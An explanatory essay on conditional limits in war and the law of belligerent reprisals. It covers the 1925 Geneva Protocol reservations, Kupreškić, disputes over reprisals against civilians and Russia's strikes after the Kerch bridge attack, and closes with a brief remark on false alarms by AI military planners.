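# Conditional restraint in war: reprisals, escalation and AI planners

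## Limits that hold only while the enemy keeps them

Some restrictions that states accept in war bind them only while the enemy observes them too. The Geneva Protocol on poison gas, signed on 17 June 1925 at a League of Nations conference on the arms trade, is a well-documented example. It forbids the parties to fight each other with "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" or with bacteriological weapons. It entered into force in 1928 and still applies. VERTIC (2025), a London organisation that works on treaty verification, counted 147 parties that year.

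Many governments joined with a reservation, a formal statement that limits a state's obligations under a treaty. The French reservation of May 1926 had two clauses. The first bound France to observe the ban only towards other states that had joined. The second ended France's obligation towards any enemy state whose armed forces or allies did not respect the ban. Britain, the Soviet Union, Canada and others attached much the same two clauses. *Protocol nopens de chemische en bacteriologische oorlog* (1955), published in the Dutch treaty gazette, the Tractatenblad, lists 44 states as parties, 20 of which had attached a condition that freed them if others broke the ban.

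A conditional limit is a restriction on one's own conduct in war that binds only while the enemy observes the same or a matching restriction. An unconditional limit binds whatever the enemy does. The parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". The two later treaties on the same weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, are unconditional. Each state commits itself separately, and both texts contain the phrase "never under any circumstances", which Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, contrasts with the Protocol's wording.

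Lawyers differ slightly on what makes the Protocol conditional. Zanders reads the text itself as a contract that no longer applies once a party breaks it, so the reservations only make explicit a condition it already contained. The Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven, writing to R. R. Baxter of Harvard in 1971, agreed with Baxter that the Protocol's obligations are reciprocal "in view of the reservations". The difference has no practical effect for Britain or France, which ratified with reservations, but it determines whether the limit was conditional at all for Germany, which ratified in 1929 without any.

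A government can set a conditional limit for itself without a treaty. The United States signed the Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1975. In June 1943, President Roosevelt declared that the country would not use gas weapons "unless they are first used by our enemies". The U.S. Department of State's history of the treaty, *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*, quotes his statement.

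### Other reasons for holding back

A side that refrains from using a weapon is not necessarily keeping a conditional limit. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994) writes that states may seek restraint because the public reviles a weapon, because leaders expect to lose political support at home and abroad if they use it, or because they fear retaliation. One can add conscience and a lack of means to these reasons.

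These cases differ in what happens after the enemy breaks the limit. A government that abstains from conscience keeps abstaining, as does one that has no gas to use. A government that fears outside opinion may or may not. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, the American-led coalition took pains to avoid civilian deaths that might appear on television and turn viewers against the war, and Iraqi misconduct would not have made those pictures less upsetting. But outsiders may be more willing to forgive the use of some other weapons if the enemy used them first, and then a restraint that began as concern for opinion works like a conditional limit.

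An observer cannot easily tell these motives apart while both sides hold back. Britain and Germany prepared for gas warfare in the Second World War and did not use gas against each other, but this alone does not show that the reservations, or the threat behind them, were the reason.

### The five parts of a conditional limit

A complete conditional limit has five parts:

- the conduct that it restrains;
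- the event that releases a side from it;
- the evidence that a side needs before it treats that event as proved;
- the response that the side may then make;
- the way in which both sides put the limit back in force.

Release here means the point at which a side stops treating its own conditional limit as binding. A breach is an act that crosses a limit, whether ordered, unauthorised or accidental. The Geneva Protocol and its reservations cover the earlier of the five parts in detail and the later ones hardly at all.

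The Protocol restrains only the use of gas in war, so a party could still develop, make and store it. The meaning of "other gases" stayed in dispute for decades. In 1930 the British government held that the ban covered tear gas. In 1970 the Foreign Secretary told Parliament that it still did, but that CS, a newer riot-control agent, fell outside the ban because it was not harmful to man. Hungary charged in 1966 that American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam broke the Protocol, and the United States denied that the Protocol applied to them. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted by 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, to condemn the use of all chemical agents in international armed conflict as contrary to international law. The United States voted against. Such a disagreement between two parties to the treaty would be dangerous, because one army could fire tear gas in the honest belief that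 it was keeping the limit, and the other could conclude that it was no longer bound by that limit.

Small differences in wording between the reservations greatly change what releases a state from its obligations. Under the British text, a gas attack by an ally of the enemy releases Britain towards the enemy itself, even if the enemy's own forces have used none. The Soviet, Romanian and Canadian versions extend this to allies "in fact", so a government would first have to decide who counts as an ally. The People's Republic of China went furthest when its foreign minister, Chou En-lai, promised in 1952 to implement the Protocol provided that all the other parties "observe them reciprocally". Read literally, this would free China if any party gassed anyone. None of the reservations in the Tractatenblad sets a minimum scale for the breach or excludes accidents, so as worded they would cover a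 single shell fired by mistake as well as a planned offensive.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation, notes that the Geneva Protocol contains no verification mechanism and that compliance is voluntary. Each side therefore judges for itself whether the other has committed an apparent breach, meaning an act that an observer takes to be a breach, rightly or wrongly. During the Korean War, the Communist side accused the United States of waging bacteriological warfare and rejected American proposals for an international investigation. The United States was not yet a party to the Protocol, but being one would not have helped, because the treaty named no one to investigate. The United Nations did not set up a standing means for its Secretary-General to investigate such allegations until 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War.

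The lack of a rule on evidence matters more because some of the reservations work automatically. The French text uses "de plein droit" (by operation of law) and the Czechoslovak text "ipso facto", so a breach releases the other side without a declaration, delay or hearing. But in all these texts release depends on what the enemy has actually done. A government that wrongly believes it has suffered a gas attack and answers with gas was still bound. It has committed the first breach itself, and the enemy may now claim release in good faith.

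The reservations state only that the ban ceases to bind, not what response is allowed. In March 1955 the Labour MP Reginald Sorensen asked in the House of Commons for the precise terms of the British reservation "in relation to the right to retaliate". The answer in Hansard (1955) repeats the clause and contains nothing about the size, targets or duration of a reply. The clause also does not require a reply in kind. On its face, it would have freed Britain to use bacteriological weapons after a gas attack, because the whole Protocol would have ceased to bind. The Dutch government avoided this by confining its reservation to gas, so that its promise about bacteriological warfare survived an enemy's breach. Britain moved to a similar position in 1991, when it gave up its right to be released from the ban on biological weapons but kept that right for chemical ones.

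Release also differs from a reprisal, which is an act that would normally break the law of war but is done to make an enemy stop breaking it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stresses that a reprisal must have this purpose and meet strict conditions. The reservations require no such purpose for release, so as far as the Protocol went, a state could have used gas under the British clause without trying to bring the enemy back to restraint.

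The British wording also does not settle whether the ban binds again, or from what day, if one side uses gas for a week and then stops. The Spanish reservation comes closest to settling this. Spain accepted the ban towards any state "accepting and observing" the same obligation, which suggests that the duty resumes when the other state observes the ban again. But the reservation contains no procedure for a side to show that it has stopped using gas.

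### Why states attach conditions, and the price

The first motive is protection against exploitation. A side that gives up a weapon while its enemy keeps using it bears the whole burden of restraint and gets none of the benefit. This fear recurred throughout the 1925 conference. Admiral de Souza e Silva of Brazil pointed out that a powerful nation outside an agreement would put the countries inside it at a dangerous disadvantage. Everyone knew he might mean Soviet Russia, which had stayed away. The two clauses of the French type address this fear by covering both an enemy that never made the promise and one that made it and broke it.

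The second motive is deterrence. An enemy has a reason not to break a ban if doing so would free the victim to respond with the same weapon. In 1970, US Secretary of State William Rogers recommended ratifying the Geneva Protocol with a reservation that would keep the right to retaliate with gas. NTI explains that many such reservations turned the ban on use into a ban on first use.

Deterrence of this kind works only if the enemy expects the victim to notice a breach and be able to answer it. Italy joined the Protocol in 1928 and still used gas in its war against Ethiopia. In 1925, delegates from countries without a chemical industry had already seen that they would have no reply to a rival with a large one. A right of release is worth little to a state without chemical weapons. A state that wants its threat to be credible also has to keep the weapon ready, which a nervous neighbour may see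 as preparation to use it first.

The larger problem is that restraint then depends on judging the enemy correctly. A mistake about what the enemy did may end a conditional limit, but not an unconditional one. A side that misses real breaches invites more of them, while a side that is too quick to see them will raise false alarms, concluding that the enemy deliberately broke a limit when it did not. Legro retells the fable of King Arthur's last battle, at Camlan, where two suspicious armies stood by during a negotiation. A soldier drew his sword to kill a snake, others took the drawn sword as the start of an attack, and the slaughter began even though nobody there had decided to fight.

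The result at Camlan was escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. States that want to prevent escalation often look for a firebreak, a clear line between kinds of warfare that both sides recognise, such as the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. A firebreak need not separate weapons by how much suffering they cause. In the Pacific war the Allies came to accept burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some considered gas illegitimate for the same task. "No gas" is attractive as a limit because both sides can recognise it more easily than "not too much gas". Alva Myrdal, the Swedish disarmament ambassador, warned of escalation if armies could use the milder chemical agents, because once some gas is permitted, an observer has to work out which gas was used.

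Limits in war can fail even when they are clear. At the start of the Second World War, Legro writes, governments wanted clear lines against escalation in submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of non-military targets and the use of gas. The limits on submarine attacks soon broke down. Those on bombing, which included pledges made in 1939, broke down later, and the limit on gas held. Accidents and unintended acts played a part in all three cases.

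Most states have since given up the condition for chemical and biological weapons. Ireland withdrew its reservation in 1972, France in 1996 and Russia in 2001. The reason, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2022), is that a right to use these weapons in reply is incompatible with the conventions of 1972 and 1993. Those conventions also ban possession, so, at least in law, a state that promises never to use gas no longer faces an enemy with a stock of it. Some reservations remain, including ones that former colonies inherited at independence. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 181 to none, with two abstentions, for *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2024), which called on states to withdraw their remaining reservations.

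All these texts assumed that ministers and commanders would decide whether the enemy had broken its word. An AI planner is an AI system that proposes or chooses military operations in pursuit of aims set by people. It may have to judge apparent breaches in minutes, before anyone can question a pilot or examine a shell fragment, and it may have to judge very many in a single campaign. If it assessed ten thousand innocent acts and mistook only one in a thousand for a deliberate breach, it would report about ten deliberate breaches that had never happened.

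## What a reprisal is in the law of war

A reprisal is a deliberate breach of the law of war, meant to make the enemy stop its own breaches. Unlike a government that claims release from a conditional limit, one that takes a reprisal accepts that the rule it breaks still binds both sides. Lawyers often write "belligerent reprisal" to distinguish this meaning from older, peacetime uses of the word.

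The *Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States*, known as the Lieber Code, set out the idea in April 1863, during the American Civil War. The jurist Francis Lieber drafted it for the Union army. Article 27 accepts retaliation as "the sternest feature of war", on the ground that a reckless enemy often leaves its opponent no other protection against repeated outrages. Article 28 forbids retaliation carried out as "mere revenge".

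President Lincoln acted on the same idea that July. Confederate forces were killing and enslaving captured Black Union soldiers. Lincoln ordered his forces to execute one Confederate prisoner for every Union soldier the enemy killed in violation of the laws of war, and to put one to hard labour for every soldier it enslaved or sold. The prisoners who would have suffered had not committed these crimes themselves. States accepted such measures because they had no reliable and timely way to enforce the law of war, as the American lawyer Michael Schmitt explains in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023). They later banned all reprisals against prisoners of war in the Geneva Convention of 1929.

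### Acts that resemble reprisals

A reprisal is meant to change what the enemy does next, which distinguishes it from revenge for what the enemy has already done. In April 2022 a Russian cluster munition killed 58 people at the railway station in Kramatorsk, where Ukrainian civilians were waiting to flee. Someone had painted on the weapon that it was payback for children. Nothing Ukraine did afterwards could have made payback unnecessary, so an attack made for that reason cannot be a reprisal.

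Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful response, such as an economic embargo or the withdrawal of a benefit to which the enemy has no legal right. It is not a reprisal, and neither is an attack on a lawful target, even one made in revenge. In January 2023 the Russian defence ministry described a missile strike on Ukrainian soldiers as revenge for an attack on a building that housed Russian troops. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets unless they are out of the fight, so Schmitt concludes that Russia did not need the law of reprisal to justify the strike. Writers use "retaliation" in different senses. The Lieber Code uses it for what lawyers now call reprisal, while the online Guide to Humanitarian Law uses it for lawful responses such as the mutual expulsion of diplomats.

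In peacetime a state may answer another's breach of international law with a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that involves no force, such as suspending its duties under a trade agreement. A countermeasure may seek reparations as well as an end to the breach, whereas a reprisal may aim only at ending breaches. States also used to carry out armed reprisals short of war. Darcy (2003), in *The Evolution of the Law of Belligerent Reprisals*, distinguishes these from reprisals in war because their legality falls under the law on resorting to force, which is separate from the law on how to fight. For the same reason, an invaded country may defend itself but may take reprisals only if the invader also breaches the rules on how to fight.

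Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a serious breach by one party can entitle another to suspend or end a treaty. Paragraph 5 makes an exception for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY, 2000) relied on this exception in the Kupreškić case, about an attack by Bosnian Croat forces on Muslims in the village of Ahmići in April 1993. The judges held that most of the law of war binds each party regardless of the enemy's conduct. Most of it is therefore unconditional, unlike the gas ban that Britain and France accepted with reservations.

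In the same case, defence lawyers listed Croat villages whose people Muslim forces had allegedly driven out. Lawyers call this plea *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". An accused person makes it after the event to escape punishment, whereas a government announces a reprisal to change the enemy's behaviour. The ICTY rejected the plea, as an American military tribunal had in 1948 when it tried members of the German High Command.

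### The conditions

Customary law binds states because states generally follow it and accept it as law. Rule 145 of the ICRC's study of customary law subjects any reprisal that international law does not already prohibit to "stringent conditions". These conditions come from the Lieber Code, the non-binding Oxford Manual of 1880, a 1928 arbitration award, the Kupreškić judgment and section 18.18 of the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual. None of these sources states every condition in full.

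A state may take reprisals only after the enemy has broken the law of war, not in anticipation of a breach. Harm alone is not enough, since much of what armies do to each other is lawful. Schmitt adds that the state must reasonably believe the breach is part of a series, because a single finished act leaves nothing to stop. A lawful reprisal is not a breach, so it cannot justify a reprisal in return, called a counter-reprisal. But a state that sincerely believes its original act was lawful will regard the enemy's reprisal as the first breach and claim the right to answer it.

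A reprisal's only purpose must be to make the enemy comply with the law of war. This excludes revenge and punishment, as well as acts that are unlikely to change the enemy's conduct, however serious the breach that provoked them.

Article 28 of the Lieber Code also requires "careful inquiry into the real occurrence", and the US manual repeats the requirement. The manual points out that the other side often cannot tell whether a bombardment that killed civilians was unlawful, because the attacker may have made a reasonable mistake or the military target may have been important enough to justify the risk. This condition has less support in the sources than most of the others. It is not listed in the Kupreškić judgment or among the seven conditions in Lindsay Moir's *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*. Both lists require a real breach,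 so a response to a breach that never happened is not a lawful reprisal, but neither list specifies how sure a government must be before it acts.

A reprisal must also be a last resort. The US manual mentions protests, demands, retorsion and notice of the threat as steps to consider first. In Kupreškić the ICTY went further and required a prior warning that had failed to stop the enemy's crimes. When it convicted Milan Martić in 2007 of ordering rocket attacks on Zagreb, it described the necessary warning as "formal". Schmitt reads the US manual less strictly, treating a formal warning as one of several ways to make sure the enemy knows what will follow if it does not stop. The US Army's 1956 manual allowed commanders to skip the other remedies if the safety of their troops required immediate drastic action and they could not catch the offenders.

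The main authority on proportion is the Naulilaa award of 1928. In October 1914, when Germany and Portugal were not yet at war, Portuguese troops killed three Germans at Naulilaa, a post on the Angolan frontier. German forces responded with six attacks. The arbitrators found that Germany had lacked a sufficient occasion for reprisals, had made no prior demand and had acted out of all proportion to the incident. Their test does not require equal harm. A reprisal also need not be of the same kind as the breach, though a reply in kind is the easiest to defend as proportionate. Some cases are clearly disproportionate, such as the killing of 2,100 Jews in alleged reprisal for the deaths of 21 German soldiers, which an American tribunal dealt with after the Second World War. Between that extreme and an exact equivalent, a government has to judge what is proportionate, and its enemy is unlikely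 to agree.

The level of authority required to order a reprisal has risen over time. The Oxford Manual required a decision by the commander in chief. The ICTY required the decision to be made at the highest political or military level and ruled out local commanders. British rules now forbid commanders in chief to order reprisals on their own initiative and require every request to go to the Cabinet.

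The government must publicly announce the act as a reprisal. A Norwegian court explained in 1946 that a reprisal is meant to change the enemy's conduct, which it can hardly do if the enemy does not know what it is for. Secret retaliation fails this condition, and so does an attack that the government justifies on other grounds.

Finally, the reprisal must end as soon as the enemy complies with the law, a requirement the ICTY treated as part of proportionality. The law of reprisal therefore specifies when the ordinary rule applies in full again, which the reservations to the gas ban mostly did not.

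Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, argues that any member of a coalition may take a reprisal on behalf of the others. Schmitt agrees, since the victim may lack the aircraft or artillery to do it. Dinstein would also allow reprisals against an ally of the offending state, but the ICRC considers this practice no longer valid. Schmitt finds the legal support for the ICRC's view somewhat weak but expects it to prevail. Reprisals may not be taken against neutral countries. In the Cysne arbitration of 1930, the arbitrators held that Germany had acted unlawfully when it destroyed a Portuguese ship in response to British violations, because Portugal was neutral.

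All these conditions concern wars between states. Under Rule 148 of the ICRC study, the parties to a civil war have no right of reprisal. Schmitt accepts this because a reprisal is an exception to rules that otherwise apply, and states have never established the exception for civil wars.

### Whom and what a reprisal may never target

A reprisal that meets every condition is still unlawful if a treaty bans reprisals against its target. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 bind almost every state, and lawyers agree that their bans on reprisals are also customary law. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which has 174 parties, greatly extended the list of protected targets.

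| Treaty provision | Reprisals banned against |
|---|---|
| First Geneva Convention, Article 46 | Wounded and sick soldiers, medical staff, chaplains, medical buildings and equipment |
| Second Geneva Convention, Article 47 | The wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea, hospital ships and their crews |
| Third Geneva Convention, Article 13 | Prisoners of war |
| Fourth Geneva Convention, Article 33 | Protected civilians, broadly those in the hands of an enemy state, and their property |
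| Protocol I, Article 20 | Civilian wounded and sick, civilian medical staff, units and transport |
| Protocol I, Article 51(6) | All civilians |
| Protocol I, Article 52(1) | All civilian objects |
| Protocol I, Article 53(c) | Monuments, works of art and places of worship that belong to a people's heritage |
| Protocol I, Article 54(4) | Things that civilians need to survive, such as crops, livestock and drinking-water supplies |
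| Protocol I, Article 55(2) | The natural environment |
| Protocol I, Article 56(4) | Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations |

The 1954 Hague Convention also bans reprisals against important cultural property, and a protocol on mines and booby-traps bans using those weapons against civilians in reprisal.

A party to Protocol I has few targets left for reprisals except enemy forces and other military objectives, which it may attack anyway. An attack on these is therefore a reprisal only if its method would otherwise be unlawful. Moir identifies two possibilities: using a lawful weapon in an unlawful way, and using a forbidden weapon. American military handbooks give the example of a state using a weapon banned by the Hague Regulations of 1907 against enemy combatants after the enemy has used the same weapon. But the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids gas under any circumstances, so its parties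 cannot use gas even as a reprisal.

### The dispute over enemy civilians

The Fourth Geneva Convention protects civilians who are in an enemy's power, for example under occupation. Its ban on reprisals does not cover people in a city that the enemy can bomb but does not control. Article 51(6) of Protocol I protects them, but only against states that have joined the Protocol. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Türkiye have not. Whether these countries may attack such civilians in reprisal therefore depends on customary law.

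In Kupreškić the ICTY held that customary law had come to forbid reprisals against civilians. The judges admitted that they could not point to consistent state practice. They relied on the Martens Clause, a passage in the 1899 Hague Convention that keeps people under the protection of "the laws of humanity" and "the public conscience" where the written rules are incomplete. In their view, the clause allowed a rule to emerge from states' belief that it was necessary, even where practice was scant. As evidence of that belief, they cited a 1970 General Assembly resolution against such reprisals and the large number of states that had ratified Protocol I. They also noted that in fifty years of wars only Iraq seemed to have claimed a right to carry them out in an actual conflict.

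The tribunal also relied on Article 3, common to all four Geneva Conventions, which forbids violence in civil wars against people who take no part in the fighting. The International Court of Justice has treated this article as a minimum for all wars. The tribunal thought it would be absurd to ban reprisals against civilians in civil wars and allow them in wars between states.

The ruling drew strong criticism. The British lawyer Christopher Greenwood objected that a state may ratify a treaty to accept a new duty, so ratification does not show that it considered itself bound already. The tribunal also did not need to decide the point, because Bosnia and Croatia had both ratified Protocol I before the attack, as the judges noted. Greenwood added that the people of Ahmići were under Croat control at the time, so the Fourth Convention protected them in any case. The British Ministry of Defence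 wrote in its manual that the reasoning was "unconvincing" and contrary to most state practice.

The ICRC sees a trend towards outlawing reprisals, but in its study of customary law it is more cautious than the tribunal. Rule 146 prohibits reprisals only against people whom the Geneva Conventions protect. In the commentary, the ICRC finds it difficult to conclude that a customary ban on reprisals against other civilians has yet formed. It finds it equally difficult to say that a right to such reprisals survives, because few states have asserted one and some of their practice is ambiguous. The Guide to Humanitarian Law goes further than the ICRC and presents the wider ban as settled custom.

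Britain joined Protocol I in 1998 with a reservation. It accepted Articles 51 to 55 on the basis that its adversary would also "scrupulously observe" them. Under the reservation, if the enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or on objects these articles protect, Britain may take measures that the articles would otherwise forbid. It may do so only to make the enemy stop, and only after the enemy has ignored a formal warning and the highest level of government has approved the measures. The measures must be proportionate, respect the 1949 Conventions and end when the violations end.

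This turns part of an unconditional treaty back into a conditional limit for Britain, one far more complete than the British reservation on gas. The enemy's attacks must be "serious and deliberate", so an accident does not meet the condition. The text also sets a purpose for the response, a limit on how far it can go and a point at which it must end. But it sets no standard of proof for deciding that an attack was deliberate.

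The United States objects to the ban on policy grounds. In 1987 the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, said that giving up the option of reprisal would remove a deterrent that protects civilians. American naval handbooks treat enemy civilians not protected by the Fourth Convention as possible objects of reprisal, although a note to the 1999 edition describes such reprisals as inappropriate in most circumstances. In 2007 the United States cast the only vote against a General Assembly resolution that restated the ban. The Pentagon kept this position when it updated its Law of War Manual in July 2023.

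Other opposition is weaker than it looks. France, Germany, Italy and Egypt also made statements when they ratified Protocol I, but these mostly reserve the right to use whatever means international law allows, which leaves open whether that law permits reprisals against civilians. According to Moir, Germany and Egypt have since accepted the ban as customary. France is less consistent. Its 2022 military manual states that civilians must never be the object of reprisals, but in comments to the International Law Commission, the UN body that develops and codifies international law, it denied that a similar ban on reprisals against the environment was customary. Israel told the commission that none of Protocol I's articles on reprisals reflected custom, though it seemed to approve of the environmental ban as a development of the law.

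The main examples of wartime practice come from the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88, when both sides attacked cities and Iraq openly defended some attacks as reprisals. The UN Security Council called on both to stop attacking civilians. Other governments accused them of ignoring their obligations, and since neither was then a party to Protocol I, Moir argues that those obligations must have been customary. Greenwood answers that UN bodies may appeal for better conduct than the law requires.

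Moir concludes that a customary ban more likely than not exists, but that it does not bind Britain and the United States because they have persistently objected to it. On this view, even a firmly established ban would not bind these two main objectors. The evidence supports the existence of a ban better than it supports the survival of a general right of reprisal. But it consists mostly of what governments have written and voted for in peacetime, and few have had to keep to those positions while an enemy was bombing their cities.

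Schmitt and Dinstein take a middle position. They would protect all civilians from reprisals, because people do not lose their rights when their government commits crimes, but they doubt that customary law gives every civilian object the same protection. In their view, a state that is not party to Protocol I might lawfully destroy some civilian property in reprisal.

The ICRC published an updated commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention in October 2025. *Protecting civilians in good faith*, by project leader Henckaerts (2025), describes it as a guide to applying the Convention today. A commentary can interpret a treaty but cannot add to it, and the Convention's ban on reprisals covers civilians whose protection nobody disputes. The argument over reprisals against people in enemy cities depends on Protocol I and customary law.

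### Russia's strikes after the Kerch bridge attack

In October 2022 an explosion damaged the Kerch bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea. Two days later Russia began a campaign of missile strikes on Ukrainian cities and power facilities. President Putin defended the attacks on the power system by asking "who started it?" He pointed to the bridge and to the power lines of the nuclear power station at Kursk, and added that such acts could not go unanswered. Moir notes that neither Russia nor Ukraine has unambiguously called its attacks reprisals. Putin's defence is still a useful test of the conditions for a reprisal.

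Putin's question concerns who acted first, but a lawful reprisal also requires that the first act was a breach. A bridge that carries supplies to an army is ordinarily a lawful target, so Russia would have to show that the attack broke some other rule, for instance by causing excessive harm to civilians. Cutting the power lines of a civilian nuclear station might be a stronger basis for complaint, if Ukraine did it and the lines served no military purpose. An inquiry would have to settle these legal questions as well as who carried out the attacks.

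Putin's remarks count against Russia on the condition of purpose. In them, he presented the strikes as an answer to what Ukraine had done and did not name a breach that Ukraine had to stop. Schmitt treats the strikes as revenge. The last condition is also impossible to apply, because without a demand Ukraine could not know what conduct would end the strikes.

Putin's remarks were not a prior warning either, because he was defending attacks already under way. At most, they could have warned Ukraine about later attacks. Schmitt writes that even if Ukraine had broken the law, the scale and scope of the Russian response would rule out a lawful reprisal. It is hard to compare damage to one bridge and some power lines exactly with a campaign against a country's electricity supply, but the Naulilaa test requires only a judgment about whether the response was out of all proportion.

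Russia comes closest to meeting the condition on authority. Putin publicly took responsibility for the strikes, and a decision by the president would meet the requirement in any of the sources. Russia at best half meets the publicity condition, because it gave a public reason for the strikes but did not announce them as a reprisal to enforce the law of war.

The choice of targets would defeat the claim even if Russia met every condition. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Protocol I, and Russia has no reservation like Britain's. If a power station was a civilian object, Article 52(1) prohibited Russia from attacking it in reprisal. If it was a military objective, Russia could attack it regardless of what had happened to the bridge, subject to the ordinary rules, including the rule against excessive civilian harm.

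## Arguments for and against reprisals

The conditions on reprisals would be pointless if reprisals never made an enemy obey the law. Supporters believe that they sometimes do, and they usually argue from the weakness of other ways to enforce the law in wartime:

1. Armies will break a law if they pay no price for doing so.
2. During a war, no other penalty comes soon enough to stop the breaches.
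3. A reprisal, or the threat of one, changes the enemy's conduct.
4. Reprisals do less harm than they prevent.

If all four claims are true, states have good reason to keep a right of reprisal as a last resort. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, quotes a nineteenth-century French lawyer who called reprisals "a means of preventing war from becoming entirely barbarous". A French military tribunal that tried German war criminals at Dijon after the Second World War observed that nobody could deny the effect of reprisals or of the fear of them, according to the Lieber Institute.

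The United States objected in 1987 that Protocol I's bans on reprisals against civilians remove a deterrent that protects them. This argument depends mainly on the threat of reprisals. An enemy that fears for its own cities may decide not to attack its opponent's, in which case no reprisal takes place. A state that has promised never to attack enemy civilians can no longer make that threat credibly.

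France had raised a related objection at the conference that drafted the Protocol. Its delegate feared that the ban on attacking civilians in reprisal would limit the right of self-defence. Nahlik (1978), who took part in the debates, reports in *Belligerent Reprisals as Seen in the Light of the Diplomatic Conference* that the French delegate cast the only vote against the article, while 77 delegations voted for it and 16 abstained.

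### Whether the law needs reprisals

Armies have other reasons to keep the law, such as discipline, their own courts and a belief that it is wrong to kill prisoners. The political scientist James Morrow found some evidence of this in a study of twentieth-century wars, reported in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009). Democracies that had ratified a treaty complied with it better than democracies that had not, even against enemies that had not joined it. But restraint rarely survived frequent and serious breaches by the enemy. Where it did, the restrained side usually had little ability to reply in kind. Morrow found only seven cases that looked like a deliberate decision to hold back, all concerning the treatment of wounded soldiers.

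Armies may therefore need to expect good treatment in return, but they do not necessarily need reprisals to secure it. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* argues that even soldiers who treat prisoners humanely because it is part of their identity hope that others will see them as worthy of the same treatment. Chilton's survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* gave qualified support to the view that democracies comply when they expect the other side to comply. That expectation can come from a treaty, an exchange of prisoners or the enemy's past behaviour.

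The ICTY disputed the claim that no other penalty comes in time. In paragraph 530 of the Kupreškić judgment, the judges conceded that reprisals had "a modicum of justification" when states had practically no other effective way to stop an enemy's crimes. But they wrote that by 2000 states could prosecute war criminals instead, which was "beginning to prove fairly efficacious".

Supporters of reprisals reply that trials come too late. The ICTY did not convict Milan Martić for the 1995 rocket attacks on Zagreb until 2007. In March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over the strikes on Ukraine's power system, and Russia launched another large attack on it later that month.

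The prospect of trial can restrain commanders during a war if they expect to lose and be tried, but those who expect to win have much less to fear. Allies, arms suppliers and neutral states can also put pressure on a government, sometimes within days, but only if it needs their help. When an enemy is winning and doesn't need outside help, it is hard to refute the claim that no remedy other than reprisals will come in time.

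### Whether reprisals change the enemy's conduct

Walzer discusses a case in which a reprisal may have worked. After the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, German forces kept shooting captured members of the French resistance, whom they regarded as traitors or rebels. By then many resistance groups had organised as the French Forces of the Interior (FFI), and their members wore insignia and carried arms openly. France's Provisional Government in Algeria protested and threatened reprisals against German prisoners. The Germans did not recognise this government and rejected the protest.

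In August, large numbers of German soldiers in southern France began to surrender to the FFI. When the FFI command at Annecy learned that the Germans had executed 80 French prisoners and were about to execute more, it decided to shoot 80 German prisoners. The Red Cross obtained a delay and asked the Germans to treat captured partisans as prisoners of war. After six days without a reply, the FFI shot the 80 men. The shootings broke the 1929 ban on reprisals against prisoners.

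The Germans apparently executed no more partisans after the reprisal. Walzer finds it hard to say how far it was responsible, since the German army was under heavy pressure and its commanders had many other things to consider.

A reprisal can restrain an enemy only if the enemy stands to lose more from the reprisal than it gains from its own breaches. This is unlikely when the victim cannot retaliate. Italy bombed Ethiopian civilians in the war of 1935–36, and Ethiopia had too few aircraft to respond in kind. Japan used gas extensively in China from 1937, and China had no chemical weapons. Morrow examined fewer than twenty cases in which his statistical model wrongly predicted that a state would not begin committing frequent, serious breaches early in a war. In at least eleven, he judged that the breach favoured the side that committed it even if the victim retaliated.

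For a reprisal to work, the enemy must also regard its own act as a breach. When British forces took reprisals in the War of 1812, an opposition member of the House of Commons asked why British soldiers did not also scalp captives when they fought Native Americans. Walzer suggests that the Native Americans did not think scalping illegitimate, so copying it would only have confirmed their idea of how people fight.

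Morrow opens his book with a case from the Second World War in which Japan threatened captured American airmen but failed to deter air raids. A Japanese law of 1942 classified the raids as crimes and punished airmen with death or at least ten years in prison. Colonel Yoshinao Sato, an intelligence and air defence officer, later testified that the law was meant to frighten American mothers and start an anti-war movement. The raids grew heavier. On 15 August 1945, after hearing the emperor announce the surrender on the radio, Sato and other officers took seventeen airmen outside Fukuoka and beheaded them, although there were no more raids to prevent.

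Supporters can answer that criminal punishment also fails to deter many people, and that when deterrence works, historians have no crime to record. But Nahlik reports that the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven, after surveying the practice in a 1971 book, concluded that reprisals were no longer "even moderately effective sanctions".

The claim that reprisals prevent more harm than they cause is very hard to test, because nobody can count the crimes that a threat has prevented. The harm they cause is easier to see. Moir writes that they tend to lead to a cycle of breaches, as they did in the Iran–Iraq War. They can also be far out of proportion to the original wrong. In 1814 a British admiral justified attacks on American towns, including Washington, as retaliation for damage that American troops had done in Canada. Secretary of State James Monroe protested that his government had already disavowed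 the officer responsible. In the House of Commons, Sir James Mackintosh called it an insolence to compare a capital city with half a dozen huts. A defender of reprisals would agree with Mackintosh and say that the legal conditions exist to rule out such cases.

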